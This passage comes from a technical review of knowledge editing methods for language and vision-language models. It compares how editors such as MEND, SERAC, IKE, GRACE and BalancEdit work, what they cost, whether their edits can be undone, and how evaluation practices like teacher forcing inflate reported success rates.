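Here $u$ is the vector that enters the matrix, called the key in ROME, and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. A fine-tuning step subtracts a small multiple of this product. But Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, point out that fine-tuning on a single correction tends to overfit, so the correction fails to carry over to other wordings, and other answers change. Their editor, MEND, uses small trained networks to turn the raw gradient into a better weight change.

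Learning to transform a full gradient would be impractical. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, and even a very simple network that took them all as input would need about two trillion parameters. MEND uses the two vectors instead, which together have only 20,000 entries. Its network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and outputs new versions, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edited matrix is

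$$\tilde{W} = W - \eta \sum_i \tilde{\delta}_i \tilde{u}_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over tokens and $\eta$ is a learned step size. MEND makes such a change in several matrices at once, usually in the last few layers.

The network learns from a collection of example corrections. At each training step, it makes one edit, and then two losses measure the result:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde{W}}(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\right)$$

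$L_e$ is low when the edited model gives the right answer $y'$ to a related question $x'$, such as a rephrasing. $L_{loc}$ is low when the model's probabilities for an unrelated input $x_{loc}$ have hardly changed after the edit. Training adjusts only MEND's networks, and the model itself stays unchanged until someone requests an edit.

At the start of training, the networks pass $u$ and $\delta$ through unchanged, so MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning and learns to improve on it. On distilGPT-2, a small text-only model, MEND succeeded on 86% of edits with this starting point and 27% without it.

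As in the worked example, an edit changes the matrix's output for another input $u'$ in proportion to the dot product $\tilde{u}^\top u'$. ROME chooses its direction from statistics about keys, while MEND can learn to choose a $\tilde{u}$ whose dot product with unrelated inputs is small. How well this protects other answers depends on the unrelated inputs used in training. Mitchell and colleagues picked those at random, so the answer to a closely related question can still change. In one of their examples, they taught a text-only model the name of Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then gave his name for the vice president too.

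Training an editor beforehand, as MEND does, makes the edits themselves faster. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEND made 10,000 edits to the text-only model GPT-J in 98 seconds. ROME took more than 12 hours, or about four seconds per edit, because it searches for a new value for each edit. MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their weight changes, which can interfere with one another. In tests on BART, another text-only model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits.

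### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

SERAC, by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, leaves the original model untouched and adds three things: a list of edit requests, a classifier and a small side model. For each new input $x$, the classifier estimates the probability that each stored request applies to it. SERAC picks the request $e$ with the highest probability, $\beta$, and chooses which model should answer:

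$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{original model}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ \text{side model}(e, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For example, the list might contain the question "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". If someone asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", the classifier should match the question to that correction. The side model then takes the correction and the new question as input, and should output "the UK" rather than repeat the stored answer.

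Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the side model separately. The classifier learns from pairs of requests and inputs labelled related or unrelated, and the side model learns to answer the related inputs. Because neither needs the original model's weights, the same trained editor can work with several models.

An edit request can specify a topic and a sentiment instead of a question and an answer. After the instruction "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", a small chatbot's replies about bananas changed from enthusiasm to complaints that they were too sweet. This is closer to changing a general behaviour than correcting a fact, but the edit still concerns a single topic that the classifier can recognise.

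When the classifier finds no relevant request, the original answer is returned unchanged, a much stronger guarantee than any small weight change can offer. But this depends on the classifier being right, and in a vision-language model it has to consider the picture as well as the question. "What is this instrument called?" can require the correction for one photograph but not for another. SERAC's poor image locality on MMEdit illustrates what can go wrong. Even when the classifier is right to apply an edit, the small side model writes the answer and may be less capable than the original.

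SERAC also retrieves only one stored edit at a time. This keeps edits from interfering with each other, but a question that depends on two of them can benefit from at most one.

### IKE: a correction in the prompt

In-context knowledge editing, or IKE, puts the correction in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. In the nadaswaram example, the prompt would contain the line "New Fact: What is this instrument called? Nadaswaram", followed by the user's question. IKE also retrieves worked examples about other facts from a training set, selecting them by similarity, and places them before these lines.

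*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of example that together are meant to teach a model when to use a correction and when to ignore it. A "copy" example repeats a new fact, an "update" example applies it to a rephrased question, and a "retain" example shows a similar question that the new fact should not affect.

The retain examples help less than one might hope. In the same paper's test on Llama-2, a text-only model, IKE made 99.6% of the requested corrections but preserved only 64.1% of unrelated answers. Pan and colleagues describe what a prompt does inside the model in a way that suggests why. When a question attends to added text, the output of an attention layer becomes a mixture:

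$$h = s\,h_{question} + (1 - s)\,h_{added}$$

The first term is the output without the added text, the second is what that text contributes for the given question, and $s$ lies between 0 and 1. Unless $s$ equals 1, the added text shifts the model's internal vectors even when the question is unrelated to it. The basic form of IKE has no mechanism for removing the correction from the prompt.

The choice of examples also affects the answer. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MO-IKE, which replaces IKE's fixed order of examples with a trained retriever. When the training signal rewarded only successful edits, the retriever stopped choosing retain examples, and in one test case the model changed an answer it should have kept. MO-IKE instead trains the retriever on several goals at once, and the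 retriever then chooses a mix of all three kinds of examples.

IKE was designed for text, so adapting it to pictures means deciding what the worked examples should contain. Wang and colleagues add a line called "Image Summary" to each example in their editor, VICE. The model writes the summary before the edit and is told to describe the visual evidence relevant to the question without answering it. For the nadaswaram, that might be the shape of the instrument and how the musician holds it. VICE also has five kinds of example instead of IKE's three, because it needs separate update and retain examples for text and for images.

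Unlike IKE, VICE checks whether a stored edit is relevant before using it. It encodes each new picture and question with a frozen CLIP model, passes the result through a small trained network, and looks for the most similar stored edit. If the similarity is above a threshold, VICE adds the correction and its examples to the prompt. Otherwise the model receives the user's question alone. VICE resembles SERAC in this respect, except that the original model writes the answer whether or not an edit is used.

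Pan and colleagues go further and combine in-context correction with changes inside the MLP. Their comparison method for the second part is T-Patcher, which adds a few new neurons to an MLP and leaves the existing weights as they are. Each new neuron has its own key and value, so the edited output is the old output plus an extra term:

$$\text{MLP}_{edited}(q) = \text{MLP}(q) + o_{extra}W_{extra}$$

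The factor $o_{extra}$ measures how strongly the input $q$ activates the added neurons. In the UniKE experiments, T-Patcher generalised poorly, IKE disturbed unrelated answers, and simply combining the two methods did not fix either problem. UniKE stores the in-context examples as internal vectors and mixes them into the attention output of the same layers that contain the added neurons. It uses the content of the question to select relevant examples, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers to guide what the added neurons learn.

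### GRACE, WISE and BalancEdit: a switch inside one layer

A memory can also sit inside the model and change the output of a single layer. GRACE, developed for long series of edits to text-only models, stores a key, a learned replacement for the layer's output, and a radius for each edit. The key is the vector that reaches the chosen layer when the model processes the edit request. If a later input produces a vector within that radius of the key, GRACE substitutes the replacement for the layer's output. DualEdit's gate makes a similar comparison but uses a similarity threshold instead of a radius.

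WISE, also designed for text-only models, makes a side copy of an MLP's output matrix and trains the corrections into the copy. For each new input, it measures how differently the copy and the original respond. A large difference suggests that the input concerns an edited fact, so WISE uses the copy. Otherwise, it uses the original. Many corrections can share one copy, which saves memory, but they can interfere with each other, as they can in any rewritten matrix. To limit this, WISE trains groups of edits on different random subsets of the copy's weights and then merges the results.

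GRACE applies much the same preset radius to every edit, and Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BalancEdit*, object that corrections differ in scope. Correcting the name of one particular cat should affect pictures of that cat only, while correcting the name of a breed should affect every cat of that breed. They illustrate the problem with an invented fact, that HP computers are now called Lenovo. After the edit, they ask each model "What brand is this computer?" about four images:

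| Image | Before the edit | After IKE or MEND | After GRACE | After BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited picture | HP | Lenovo | Lenovo | Lenovo |
| Another HP computer | HP | Lenovo | HP | Lenovo |
| A Dell computer | Dell | Lenovo | Dell | Dell |
| A black image | Black | Lenovo | Black | Black |

This is a single example chosen to show BalancEdit at its best, but it illustrates two opposite failures. IKE and MEND apply the correction everywhere, even where there is no computer, while GRACE applies it only to the original picture.

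BalancEdit also stores a key and a radius, but it stores a copy of one matrix in the layer instead of a replacement output, and fine-tunes that copy on the new fact. The key is the average of the vectors that reach the layer during the edit request. For a later input, BalancEdit uses the tuned copy if the input's vector lies within the radius of the key, and the original weights otherwise.

To set the radius, BalancEdit measures two distances from the key $k$. The first is to a version of the request with a rephrased question and the same picture, which the edit should certainly cover. The second is to the original question with a completely black image, which the edit should certainly leave alone. The radius lies between them:

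$$\epsilon = (1 - \alpha)\,d(\text{rephrasing}, k) + \alpha\,d(\text{black image}, k)$$

Suppose the rephrasing is at distance 2, the black image is at distance 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Then

$$\epsilon = 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$$

An input at distance 3 triggers the edit, but one at distance 5 does not. The model can write the rephrasing itself, so the method does not need a collection of related and unrelated pictures.

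The published experiments, however, use $\alpha$ the other way round. Guo and colleagues report that the black image alone sets the radius when $\alpha = 0$, and the rephrasing does when $\alpha = 1$. The radius in the example would then be 8.4, and the input at distance 5 would also trigger the edit. Zhu and colleagues describe the weights as they appear in the formula. Anyone reproducing the method should check which version the code uses.

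On MiniGPT-4, a radius equal to the distance from the key to the black image gave 95.19% image generality but only 16.30% locality, so most of the unrelated test inputs must have been closer to the key than the black image was. A radius equal to the distance to the rephrasing gave perfect locality, but the correction then reached only 24.22% of other images and 45.94% of rephrased questions. Neither distance matches the range of inputs the correction should cover, and the result depends heavily on where the radius falls between them.

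The black image seems less important than the weighting. A white image worked about as well, while a random unrelated example gave a poorer balance between generality and locality. Guo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model, using five unrelated examples. Zhu and colleagues found that tuning for each model matters in medical models too, because a radius that suited one model could be far too large or too small for another. They attribute this to differences in how close together the models' internal vectors are.

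When to apply an edit and what form it takes are separate choices, so researchers can freely combine different options for each. Zhu and colleagues built a hybrid, BELoRA, that keeps BalancEdit's radius but stores LoRA matrices instead of the tuned copy. On Huatuo-7B, a medical model, BELoRA did better overall than BalancEdit or LoRA alone.

### What the editors need, and whether an edit can be undone

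The methods differ considerably in how much preparation they require and what they have to store:

| Editor | Needed before the first edit | Access to the model | Added by each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Statistics about keys from a large text sample | Weights | A change to one matrix |
| MultEdit | Nothing | Weights | A change to one matrix |
| MEND | Example corrections to train on | Weights | Changes to several matrices |
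| SERAC | Example corrections to train the classifier and side model | Answers only | One stored request |
| IKE | A pool of example facts | Prompt only | A longer prompt |
| GRACE | A radius | One layer | A key, a replacement output and a radius |
| WISE | Unrelated examples to train the switch | One layer | A change to a shared copy of a matrix |
| BalancEdit | A few unrelated examples to choose $\alpha$ | One layer | A key, a radius and a tuned matrix |

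Guo and colleagues timed four of these editors on BLIP-2. MEND took 22 hours to train on 6,346 examples, and IKE took 12 hours to index the same number of facts, while GRACE and BalancEdit needed no such preparation. But IKE and MEND were faster for a single edit: IKE took 0.38 seconds, MEND 1.48, BalancEdit 8.04 and GRACE 32.67. Someone with only a few errors to fix would finish sooner with BalancEdit, and MEND becomes faster overall only after many thousands of edits.

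Memory-based editors must compare each new question with their stored entries, which Guo and colleagues concede slows the model down. Storage can also become a problem. In one medical model that Zhu and colleagues tested, the matrix that BalancEdit tunes has 13.8 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a separate copy of the matrix would take up about 28 megabytes for each edit, or 28 gigabytes for 1,000 edits, whereas a SERAC entry contains only the edit request.

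Edits are easiest to undo with SERAC and IKE. Deleting the request from SERAC's list or the new fact from IKE's prompt restores the earlier behaviour exactly. T-Patcher's added neurons are also easy to remove if there is a record of which neurons belong to which edit.

Guo and colleagues list reversibility among BalancEdit's advantages, since each correction has its own entry. This holds for edits that are far apart. But when a new edit falls within the radius of an old one, BalancEdit starts from the old tuned matrix, so the new entry can retain the earlier correction after the old entry is deleted. The version of GRACE that Zhu and colleagues describe has a similar problem because it merges overlapping entries. Removing a single correction is harder still in WISE, where many corrections share a matrix.

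Weight-rewriting editors have no entry to delete, but someone who has saved the weight change can subtract it. This restores the earlier model exactly if the edit was the most recent one, but it may not if other edits followed, because the editor calculated each later change for the matrix as it stood at the time. In the two-dimensional example, if a second edit had given (0.8, 0.6) a new value, subtracting the first edit would shift that value by 80% of the first correction, making the second edit inaccurate. It is safer to restore a saved copy of the original model and redo all the other edits.

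## How far can reported success rates be trusted?

An editing method can score close to 100% on reliability even if the edited model gives a wrong or garbled answer when someone simply asks it the question. The score depends on how researchers collect the answers, which errors they correct, which other questions they check and which model they edit.

### Teacher forcing

A model writing an answer normally builds on its own earlier tokens. In teacher forcing, the tester instead supplies the correct answer up to each position and collects only the model's prediction for the next token. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, a single pass through the model yields all the predictions, and none of them depends on the earlier ones:

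$$\hat{a}_j = \arg\max_t \; p(t \mid v, q, a^*_{<j})$$

When a model generates text freely, it predicts each token using its own earlier tokens, $\hat{a}_{<j}$, rather than the correct ones, $a^*_{<j}$. The usual score is the share of positions where the predicted token $\hat{a}_j$ matches the correct token $a^*_j$.

Suppose an edit has failed and the model still calls the nadaswaram an oboe. Suppose also that the model splits "nadaswaram" into four tokens:

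| Position | Text supplied after the question | Prediction | Correct token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "oboe" | "nad" | Wrong |
| 2 | "nad" | "as" | "as" | Right |
| 3 | "nadas" | "war" | "war" | Right |
| 4 | "nadaswar" | "am" | "am" | Right |

The token score is 75%, even though the model would write "oboe" without help. The first letters of a rare word nearly determine the rest, so most of the score comes from completing the word's spelling.

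A perfect score is more informative because a model that predicts every token correctly, and always writes its most probable token, will write the same answer without being given the correct earlier tokens. Counting only complete matches removes the partial credit. This made little difference for the best editors in the MMEdit results of Cheng and colleagues, where MEND's score on BLIP-2 fell by less than one point.

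*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), a benchmark for models that also produce images, scores text edits by only the first token of the answer. If the right answer were "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that wrote "Wilhelm Wundt" could pass.

### The same edits under a realistic test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much an editor's success depends on the test. They used three text-only models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so the size of the effect may differ in vision-language models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from three standard question-answering datasets, and for each model kept only the questions it had got wrong. They corrected each error separately, starting from the original model every time. The six methods tested were ROME, MEND, GRACE, WISE, MEMIT (a successor to ROME that can write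 many facts at once) and FT-M (a form of fine-tuning).

The usual editing test gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, and cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. The score is the share of output tokens that match that answer. The realistic test adds instructions before the question, lets the model generate text until it stops on its own, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right.

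Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in the realistic one. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2 alone. Scores also fell on two older editing benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions cannot explain most of the drop on QAEdit.

Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the test separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. Arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above, their results for five of the methods are, in per cent:

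| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| The model writes its own answer | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The model decides when to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instructions precede the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

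Removing teacher forcing lowered most methods' scores only slightly here, although the paper's abstract singles it out. By far the largest drop came when the model had to generate the end of the answer itself. Removing teacher forcing had a larger effect when instructions preceded the question, lowering the token score by between 8 and 38 points.

The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. A reader would still learn who won from that answer. Another model gave the right date for April Fools' Day but continued, "ends at noon on April 2nd", which made its answer wrong. The drop therefore partly reflects bad writing rather than failed corrections, although an edit that leaves a model repeating itself is hardly successful.

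Instructions helped every method except GRACE, probably because they made the model more likely to give a short answer and stop. GRACE's score fell to zero, apparently because even a few lines of instructions moved the input's internal vector outside the stored radius.

Scores on the two tests also differed after many edits. After 1,000 successive corrections to Llama-2, FT-M scored 97.3% in the usual test and 53.1% in the realistic one, and WISE scored 80.2% and 19.5%. Across all methods and models, the average score in the realistic test was only about 10%. Yang and colleagues did not test in-context editors such as IKE, which might do better because they don't change the model's weights.

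Testing practice is changing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), also about text-only models, treats free writing as a core measure and notes that many editing methods do much worse on it after changing the weights aggressively.

### Was there an error to correct?

A high score after an edit means little if the model already knew the answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the text-only Llama-2-7B on the questions from three common editing datasets before making any edits. It answered 37%, 47% and 61% correctly. On the easiest dataset, one fine-tuning method scored 66.7% after editing, a gain of only about five points.

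Huang and colleagues then built a benchmark from facts in Wikidata, keeping only questions that the model being tested had answered wrongly. FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of these errors in Llama-2 and Mistral. The ranking of editors can also depend on the test. GRACE generally corrected the most errors on this benchmark but came close to last in the realistic test of Yang and colleagues.

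Another way to make sure the model does not already give the requested answer is to invent a false one. A benchmark might relabel photographs of nadaswarams as "oboe" and check whether the model adopts the new name. As *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains, such an answer would not have been in the training data, so the model is unlikely to give it unless the edit has worked. The same edits can also be used on every model, which makes comparison easy.

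But invented facts create contradictions. Nikandrou and colleagues point out that once nadaswarams are called oboes, a photograph of a real oboe has no clear right answer. The task also differs from most repairs. Replacing a name the model knows with a false one does not show that an editor can teach the model to recognise an instrument it could never name.

Nikandrou and colleagues therefore collected each model's own recognition errors: 871 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 864 for the 8-billion version and 796 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The drawback is that each model gets a slightly different test, though any two of these sets overlap by at least 90%. MMEdit also uses real errors, but mostly BLIP-2's, so when researchers run it on LLaVA-1.5, that model may already give some of the corrected answers.

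Editing methods can score high even when tested on real errors. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, MEND corrected 93.1% of the errors collected by Nikandrou and colleagues. In *ReasonEdit*, which also uses each model's own errors, MEND corrected 33% on one dataset and 28% on another with the same model. The two results are hard to compare because the questions in *ReasonEdit* are multiple-choice and require reasoning about the picture instead of naming an object.

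*ReasonEdit* includes results for the unedited model, which most tables of results lack. On one dataset, LLaVA-1.5 got every original question wrong before editing, but answered 52% correctly when a similar image replaced the original. After editing with MEND, it answered 45% of these correctly. The edits had made the model worse on these questions, but without the 52% baseline, the 45% would look like partial success at generalising.

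### Testing close to the edit

Ma, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ComprehendEdit*, make three criticisms of earlier tests for vision-language models, mainly MMEdit.

MMEdit covers a narrow range of tasks. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort 8,439 of its questions by type. The model labelled 4,854 of them as object recognition, 16 as spatial relationships and 8 as reading text in the picture. Their own benchmark has 17,932 questions that BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 had both got wrong, spread over eight tasks that include counting and reading charts.

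The test images are synthetic. Generating an image from a caption can change what the picture shows, so the requested answer may no longer be right for the new image. Ma and colleagues therefore drop image generality and use only real pictures.

The third and most serious criticism is that MMEdit's locality tests can miss damage to questions similar to the edited one. The tests use general-knowledge questions and picture questions from another dataset, OK-VQA, and both have little to do with the edit.

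To look for such damage, Ma and colleagues take other questions from the same source as the edit $s$ and divide them into those the original model got wrong, $D_{wrong}(s)$, and those it got right, $D_{right}(s)$. The Knowledge Generalization Index (KGI) is the edited model's accuracy on the first group, and the Knowledge Preservation Index (KPI) is its accuracy on the second:

$$\text{KGI} = \mathbb{E}_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(v',q',a') \in D_{wrong}(s)}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v',q') = a']$$

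$$\text{KPI} = \mathbb{E}_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(v',q',a') \in D_{right}(s)}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v',q') = a']$$

For example, suppose an edit teaches the model that a bird it called an eagle is a parrot. KGI could include another parrot that the model had called an eagle, and KPI could include a gorilla that it had named correctly. Testing every question after every edit would take too long, so Ma and colleagues test only the four most similar and four least similar questions. They measure similarity once by picture and once by wording, which gives two versions of each index.

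Editors that had done well on MMEdit scored poorly on both indices. On BLIP-2 with MMEdit's questions, no method scored above 16% on either index. IKE was weak on both. MEND preserved answers to the distant OK-VQA questions well but corrected few of the model's other errors.

The clearest evidence comes from HICE, Ma and colleagues' own editor. Like IKE, it puts corrections in the prompt, but a classifier first decides whether the question needs them. The classifier is trained only to separate the benchmark's own questions from those in the two locality datasets. HICE also stores examples of locality questions that the classifier finds difficult. On MiniGPT-4, adding these examples raised image locality from 36.04% to 77.80%, but KPI by picture similarity fell slightly, from 8.92% to 8.15%. The examples made HICE much better at recognising questions from the locality test but no better at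 protecting answers to questions like the edit.

KPI is easy to interpret because an unedited model should score 100%, whereas KGI has no obvious target. Teaching a model to recognise a parrot should help it recognise other parrots, but there is no reason to expect it to help with counting cats, and the same pool of questions could include both. A low KGI may therefore mean only that most of the questions were unrelated to the edit.

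Examples in Ma and colleagues' paper also suggest that their scores depend on teacher forcing. After a SERAC edit about a parrot, BLIP-2 answered a question about the ratio of two chart segments with "par.45" instead of 0.33. A model writing freely would be unlikely to continue "par" with ".45". Teacher forcing would explain the answer, because the tester replaces the model's first prediction, a piece of "parrot", with the correct "0", and the model continues from there. The edit clearly affected an unrelated question, but the exact percentages reported may not match what a user would see.

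### Old models

In 2024, Pan et al. and Ma et al. still used MMEdit's original test models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Guo et al. did the same for BalancEdit in 2025. Using the same models makes new editors easy to compare with old ones, but it gives little information about how the editors work on newer models.

*ReasonEdit* tested the same editors on LLaVA-1.5 and on the newer Qwen3-VL. These are the results on one of its datasets, in per cent:

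| Editor | Reliability, LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Reliability, Qwen3-VL (8B) | Locality, LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Locality, Qwen3-VL (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 83 | 64 | 53 | 36 |
| MEND | 52 | 33 | 40 | 27 |
| BalancEdit | 83 | 66 | 49 | 31 |
| GRACE | 98 | 98 | 99 | 86 |
| IKE | 87 | 92 | 59 | 51 |

The three methods that train weights made fewer corrections on the newer model and did more damage. GRACE and IKE corrected at least as many errors, but they also disturbed more unrelated answers. The model's age may not be the cause, because each model had its own set of errors and an editor's settings may suit one model better than another. Even so, a score on BLIP-2 or LLaVA-1.5 may not apply to a current model.

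### What a sound test would include

For the nadaswaram, a sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a current model and confirm that it names the instrument wrongly. Put all the other test questions to it as well, so that there is a score from before the edit.
2. Make the edit, then ask the question with the kind of instructions the model would receive in normal use. Let it write until it stops, and judge the whole answer.
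3. Repeat the question in other words and with real photographs of other nadaswarams.
4. Ask about things that resemble the edit and that the model had right, such as an oboe or a clarinet, as well as about unrelated things.
5. Do the same with a fine-tuned version of the model, and tune its settings as carefully as the editor's.

Free-form answers have to be graded, and the grading can also contain errors. Nikandrou and colleagues used a language model to grade answers when testing models' knowledge before editing. They compared its grades with their own on 150 answers and found an agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing methods, but not for distinguishing two editors whose scores are one point apart. Existing editing libraries can also be a problem because they use teacher forcing, so Zhu and colleagues wrote their scoring code from scratch.

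## Does a correction carry over to new images, wordings and inferences?

Most editing methods pass tests that reword the question or show the same thing in another photograph. They do much worse when the model has to draw a conclusion from the corrected answer. Some edited models give the name the edit specified for the person in a picture, but apparently still recognise someone else.

### New wordings and new photographs

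Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built the *VLKEB* benchmark from real photographs instead of synthetic images like those in MMEdit. Each edit gives a picture a false name, such as "Fort Smith" for a photograph of Wichita Falls, Texas. With each of the six methods tested, including two forms of fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 gave the new name for more than 97% of reworded questions and more than 97% of other photographs of the same thing.

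The photographs are less varied than they could be, because Huang and colleagues used CLIP to find pairs of very similar images, then checked by hand that the view or appearance differed. A model can also score high without having tied the new name to the right city. SERAC's correction carried over to 99.93% of the other photographs, but only 1.91% of answers about similar pictures of other things were preserved, so SERAC must have applied the correction almost everywhere.

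Nikandrou and colleagues set a harder test. The Golden Gate Bridge is the same object from every angle, but two nadaswarams can differ in make and setting, and a useful correction should cover both. These are some of their results for single edits to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, in per cent:

| Method | Reworded question | Photograph of another example | Unrelated image answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
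| Fine-tuning the projector | 79.8 | 22.6 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 84.5 | 70.3 | 84.4 |
| MEND | 89.2 | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| IKE | 96.4 | 96.4 | 29.9 |
| GRACE | 2.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 |
| WISE, with a switch trained on text | 97.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 |
| WISE, with a switch trained on images | 86.5 | 78.2 | 79.8 |

All of these methods corrected at least 86% of the original errors, but they differed widely in how often the corrections carried over to new examples and left unrelated answers unchanged. IKE's corrections carried over to nearly every new example but changed most unrelated answers, while GRACE's rarely carried over beyond the photograph used for the edit. MEND came closest to correcting new examples without changing unrelated answers. DPO scored within half a point of fine-tuning the last layer on all three measures.

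Fine-tuning the projector carried over to 22.6% of new examples here, while tuning the vision side of LLaVA-1.5 carried over to 97.55% of new photographs in VLKEB. The models differ, but the choice of pictures probably matters too. A projector adjusted to fit one photograph may work on a very similar photograph but not on one of a different instrument.

For memory-based editors, how far a correction carries over also depends on a setting, such as the similarity threshold in VICE, the editor of Wang and colleagues. On the question-answering half of MMEdit, VICE scored 98.4% on new images with a threshold of 0.50 and preserved 75.0% of answers about unrelated images. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the score on new images to 65.3%. At the chosen value of 0.65, both scores were about 97%, which suggests that MMEdit's related and unrelated images are fairly easy to tell apart.

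### Drawing conclusions from the correction

Portability measures whether the model can use a corrected fact in further inferences. Suppose an edit makes the model identify a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. If someone then asks in which country the person in the picture plays, the answer should change from the United States to Saudi Arabia. Huang and colleagues write the score as

$$\text{Portability} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v, q_p) = a_p]$$

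where $v$ is the edit image, $q_p$ is a question that depends on the new identity, and $a_p$ is the answer that follows from it. On LLaVA-1.5, their results were:

| Method | Reliability (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 99.59 | 30.23 |
| MEND | 99.54 | 40.39 |
| SERAC | 99.93 | 45.03 |
| Knowledge Editor | 99.07 | 48.62 |
| Fine-tuning the vision side | 99.80 | 54.43 |
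| IKE | 99.99 | 63.33 |

These scores overstate how well the editing methods worked, because unedited models averaged 36.80% on the same kind of question by getting some of the answer's tokens right. MEND's 40.39% may therefore represent almost no gain, and fine-tuning the last layer probably made the model worse. IKE has an advantage because it puts the correction in the prompt, where the model can reason from it as from any other text. With nearly all methods and models, scores fell further as the chain of facts grew from one step to four.

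Editing the second fact as well raised portability considerably. In the example, this means first correcting the name the model gives the person in the picture, then separately teaching it that Ronaldo plays in Saudi Arabia. On LLaVA-1.5, portability rose from 40.39% to 70.73% for MEND and from 30.23% to 74.79% for last-layer fine-tuning. But the second edit supplies the answer that the test asks for. Huang and colleagues found that SERAC often retrieved only the second correction, and they compare this to giving the model a cheat sheet. The methods that rewrite weights may benefit in a similar way, since training has just made the right answer more likely.

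*MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test beyond names to referees' gestures and personal information, such as what a user's toy means to them. After an edit about the gesture for offside, a test question might include an image of two assistant referees making different signals and ask for the colour of the top worn by the one signalling offside. The model has to recognise the gesture, pick out the right person and identify the colour of their top. No method scored above 6.70% on such questions with BLIP-2. On LLaVA-1.5, average portability across all three kinds of knowledge ranged from 22.94% for last-layer fine-tuning to 33.42% for IKE.

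Part of the problem is that many of these edits failed. On questions with a picture, MEND made only 46.33% of the requested corrections on LLaVA-1.5, and IKE made 61.54%. A model cannot reason from a correction it has not learned, so VLKEB, where nearly every edit succeeded, gives clearer evidence of a problem with inference. The corrections that succeeded in MMKE-Bench mostly carried over to other photographs, where MEND scored 45.78%. Projector fine-tuning had more trouble with gestures, where its score fell from 51.41% on the pictures used for the edits to 40.72% on new ones.

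Both benchmarks mostly replace true information with false information. Nikandrou and colleagues found the same weakness when they corrected real errors. They tested two kinds of inference:

- **From picture to fact.** The tester shows the edit photograph and asks, "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" The model has to recognise the nadaswaram and recall something about it.
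- **From picture to description.** The tester asks in text alone what a nadaswaram looks like, to see whether learning to name the photograph also improved the model's knowledge of the instrument.

Across three models, every method scored between 7% and 28% on both tests. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scores on picture-to-fact questions ranged from 13.8% to 23.2%. This model answers fewer than 40% of such questions correctly even when told the object's name, so a perfect score was not realistic. The edits should still have narrowed the gap in accuracy between seeing the object and reading its name, but they left most answers unchanged. In a sample of 422 picture-to-fact questions, 366 answers stayed the same, 35 went from wrong to right and 21 went from right to wrong.

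No method improved this model's score on the text-only descriptions. Fine-tuning the projector cannot affect questions without a picture, so its score of 21.3% should equal the unedited model's, and no other method scored higher.

Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that corrected models may fail on picture-to-fact questions because they identify the object too late, after the layers that recall facts about it. Most of the methods they tested change the second half of the backbone, which may be early enough to correct the name but too late to retrieve the associated facts. Fine-tuning the projector, which acts before the backbone, scored two to five points higher on these questions than fine-tuning the last layer. This advantage is small, and it may not come from timing, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

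### A new name with the old facts

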